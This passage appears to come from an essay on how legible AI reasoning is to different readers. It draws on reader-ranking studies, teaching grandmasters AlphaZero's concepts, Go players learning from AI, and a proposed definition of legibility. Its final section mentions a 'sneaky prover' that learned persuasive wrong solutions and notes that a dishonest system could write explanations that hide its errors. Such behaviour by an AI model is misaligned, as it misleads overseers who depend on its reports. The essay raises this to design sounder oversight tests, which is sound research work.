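These three studies set different tasks, so their disagreement may not be due only to differences between readers. Roytburg and colleagues also tried different readers on the same tasks, and the rankings hardly changed. The correlation between the rankings from their two small models was 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order, and somewhat stronger readers produced mostly similar rankings. Among these readers, then, some models' reasoning was more helpful than others' regardless of which reader was used.

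Small models were better at spotting wrong solutions to maths problems when the reasoning came from models high in the ranking, but on graduate-level science questions this advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. They think the small models didn't know enough science, in which case clearer writing by itself wouldn't have helped.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

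If a reader lacks the knowledge to follow a system, teaching the reader may work better than changing the text. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess without studying human games and plays better than any person. They looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

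AlphaZero's neural network turns a chess position into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a set of weights for those numbers, which gives each position a score. If a position produced the numbers 4, 1 and 7, and the weights were 2, 0 and 1, its score would be 8 + 0 + 7 = 15. They searched for useful concepts in four steps:

1. They collected positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. Such positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late in its training.
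2. In each position, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with worse ones it had considered. They looked for weights, most of them zero, that gave the preferred sequence a consistently higher score, or a consistently lower one if the idea was to avoid something.
3. They tested whether another player could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than a fifth of the test positions. It studied some examples of the concept and then tried new ones. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the concepts.
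4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce its weights more accurately than patterns from human games could. This removed another 27.1 percent of what was left.

About 17 of every thousand candidates would survive both filters. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each tried puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's best play in those puzzles and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

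| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 positions (25 percent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 percent), where solving a position means choosing AlphaZero's move. Of the 13 concepts tested, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

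In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, where it attacked a knight and tempted Black to chase it away with a pawn. The bishop then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance left Black's king more exposed, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen a few moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues could describe the moves but admitted that they might not have captured the whole idea in words, so the grandmaster may have learned to use an idea that no one had fully explained.

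The experiment's main weakness is that it had no control group for the grandmasters. Some of them could have tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions in between, or could have studied its play in unrelated positions instead. Without such a group, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may just have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The puzzles were assigned to the two tests at random, but there were so few that the second test could well have been easier by chance. The AI students did have a comparison group, which studied random positions from AlphaZero's games and improved much less.

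### Go players with and without an AI teacher

The board game Go offers a larger test because many players began studying with AI at about the same time. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. According to *Computers and chess masters*, the quality of human moves was fairly stable until a free AI program for Go came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points within two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones.

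Other changes might have caused this, but *Computers and chess masters* also describes a study by Shin and colleagues that had a comparison group. Go players with access to the AI program improved significantly, while players in the Korean army, who didn't have access, did not improve significantly over the same period. Players weren't assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, the comparison is better evidence that AI caused the improvement than before-and-after scores alone.

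Better moves don't prove better understanding, since players can memorize openings that an AI recommends. Shin and colleagues also found that players made more novel decisions after these programs appeared, and that this novelty was associated with better play. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* likewise reports more innovation in human openings between 2018 and 2021. Players could still be copying, because an AI can supply many new moves, but the novelty makes it unlikely that they were all copying a fixed list.

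Games are unusually good places to learn from an AI because players can try an idea hundreds of times and every game ends with a clear result. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls gameplay a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. By contrast, a mathematician who reads a machine proof may get only one or two chances to use its idea, and may need years to find out whether the attempt worked.

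### Legibility as a relation

These experiments measured different things, including people's ratings, their ability to spot errors and their choice of chess moves. For a derivation, a definition that covers both the text and the reader would be:

**The legibility of a derivation to a reader is how much higher the reader scores on new questions after studying it than without it, given the same time and tools.**

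The questions have to be new, or readers could do well by memorizing the text. They might ask where the proof uses a certain assumption, how to fill in a missing step, or whether the same method works for a related theorem. Subtracting the score readers get without the derivation removes the effect of what they already knew. The questions also have to be hard enough that readers can't answer them all beforehand. Otherwise even a clear proof couldn't raise their scores, as when a professor reads a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

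Suppose an AI system proves a theorem in number theory and supplies both the Lean code and a written digest. Researchers recruit number theorists who don't know Lean, and programmers who know Lean but little number theory. They randomly divide each group into three parts. One part studies the Lean code for two hours, another studies the digest, and the last gets neither. Everyone then answers the same 20 questions without an AI assistant.

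| Readers (invented scores out of 20) | Neither text | Lean code | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number theorists | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Programmers | 3 | 9 | 4 |

The Lean code raises the programmers' score by 6 but does not raise the number theorists' score, so it is legible to the programmers and not to the number theorists. The digest raises the number theorists' score by 7 and the programmers' by only 1, so which text is more legible depends on who reads it.

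If the digest had raised both groups' scores by 7 and the Lean code had raised both by 2, we could reasonably treat legibility as a property of the text. If the programmers had gained 6 from either text and the number theorists nothing from either, the difference would lie in the readers. Researchers need at least two texts and two kinds of reader to distinguish these cases from the one in the table. The prover-verifier experiment mostly changed the text, and the chess experiment taught the readers, so neither could distinguish the cases alone. Roytburg and colleagues changed both, and for small language models their results are closest to the first case, where some texts are better for everyone.

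Time and tools can change the result as much as expertise does. A judge with 45 seconds may miss an error that the same judge would find in ten minutes. If the number theorists in the example had a month to learn Lean, the code might become legible to them without anyone rewriting it. Researchers should therefore always report the test conditions with the score.

### Texts that are worse for everyone

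An obvious objection is that some writing is simply bad. Nobody would say that the rambling solutions from the first OpenAI experiment were legible to the right reader. Shuffling the lines of a proof makes it harder for every reader, so illegibility seems to be a property of the text.

The definition allows one text to be less legible than another for a whole group, even all people, if every reader in the group gains less from it. But this depends on which readers are in the group. Pale grey print on white paper is harder for everyone to read than black print, but a scanner that adjusts the contrast may read both equally well. Similarly, a program could put the shuffled lines of a Lean proof back in order by checking which steps depend on which. Most of the small models learned best from R1's reasoning, even though it scored lowest with people.

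So an author can often improve a proof without knowing exactly who will read it, by removing unnecessary steps or explaining an unusual symbol. Other changes help some readers and hinder others. A page on basic number theory might help the programmers in the example but waste the number theorists' time. Developers who want an AI system to write legibly for its overseers can start with improvements that help everyone. After that, they have to decide whose needs come first or let the system write different versions for different readers.

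### When an AI does the explaining

Readers increasingly have an AI model that can explain a difficult text to them, so it may be unclear whose understanding a test is measuring. None of the experiments above tested people who read a formal proof with such help. Suppose the number theorists in the invented example get an AI assistant that knows Lean. They score 9 with the assistant but no proof, and 16 with the assistant and the Lean code. The code is now legible to them because it raises their score by 7, whereas it didn't raise their score at all without the assistant.

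To find out who understood the proof, the researchers could take the assistant away and ask 20 new questions. If the number theorists still scored about 16, they would have learned the argument. If they fell back to 8, the assistant had probably been answering the questions while they passed its answers on. The researchers could also test the assistant alone. If it scored 16, the number theorists would have added nothing that the test could detect. Alpöge's note about the Riemann proof raises the same question, since he partly paraphrased a machine-written summary and readers can't tell from the note which parts he could have explained himself.

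Which of these scores matters depends on what the reader needs to do. A mathematician who wants to develop the idea will probably need to understand some of it without help. An overseer only has to decide whether to rely on the system's reasoning and can keep using the assistant, so the relevant score is the one they get together. But if the assistant is a copy of the system it explains, it may repeat the system's mistakes, and a dishonest system could write explanations that hide them. OpenAI's sneaky prover learned to write persuasive solutions with wrong answers, and a model could similarly learn to write persuasive but wrong explanations.

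A test for overseers should include faulty reasoning with confident explanations. If an overseer accepts 95 of 100 sound arguments and 90 of 100 faulty ones, the explanations have hardly helped the overseer tell good reasoning from bad, even if they seemed to make sense. With formal proofs, the proof checker would reject faulty derivations, so the test would have to use valid proofs with misleading explanations of what the theorem means or why it is true.
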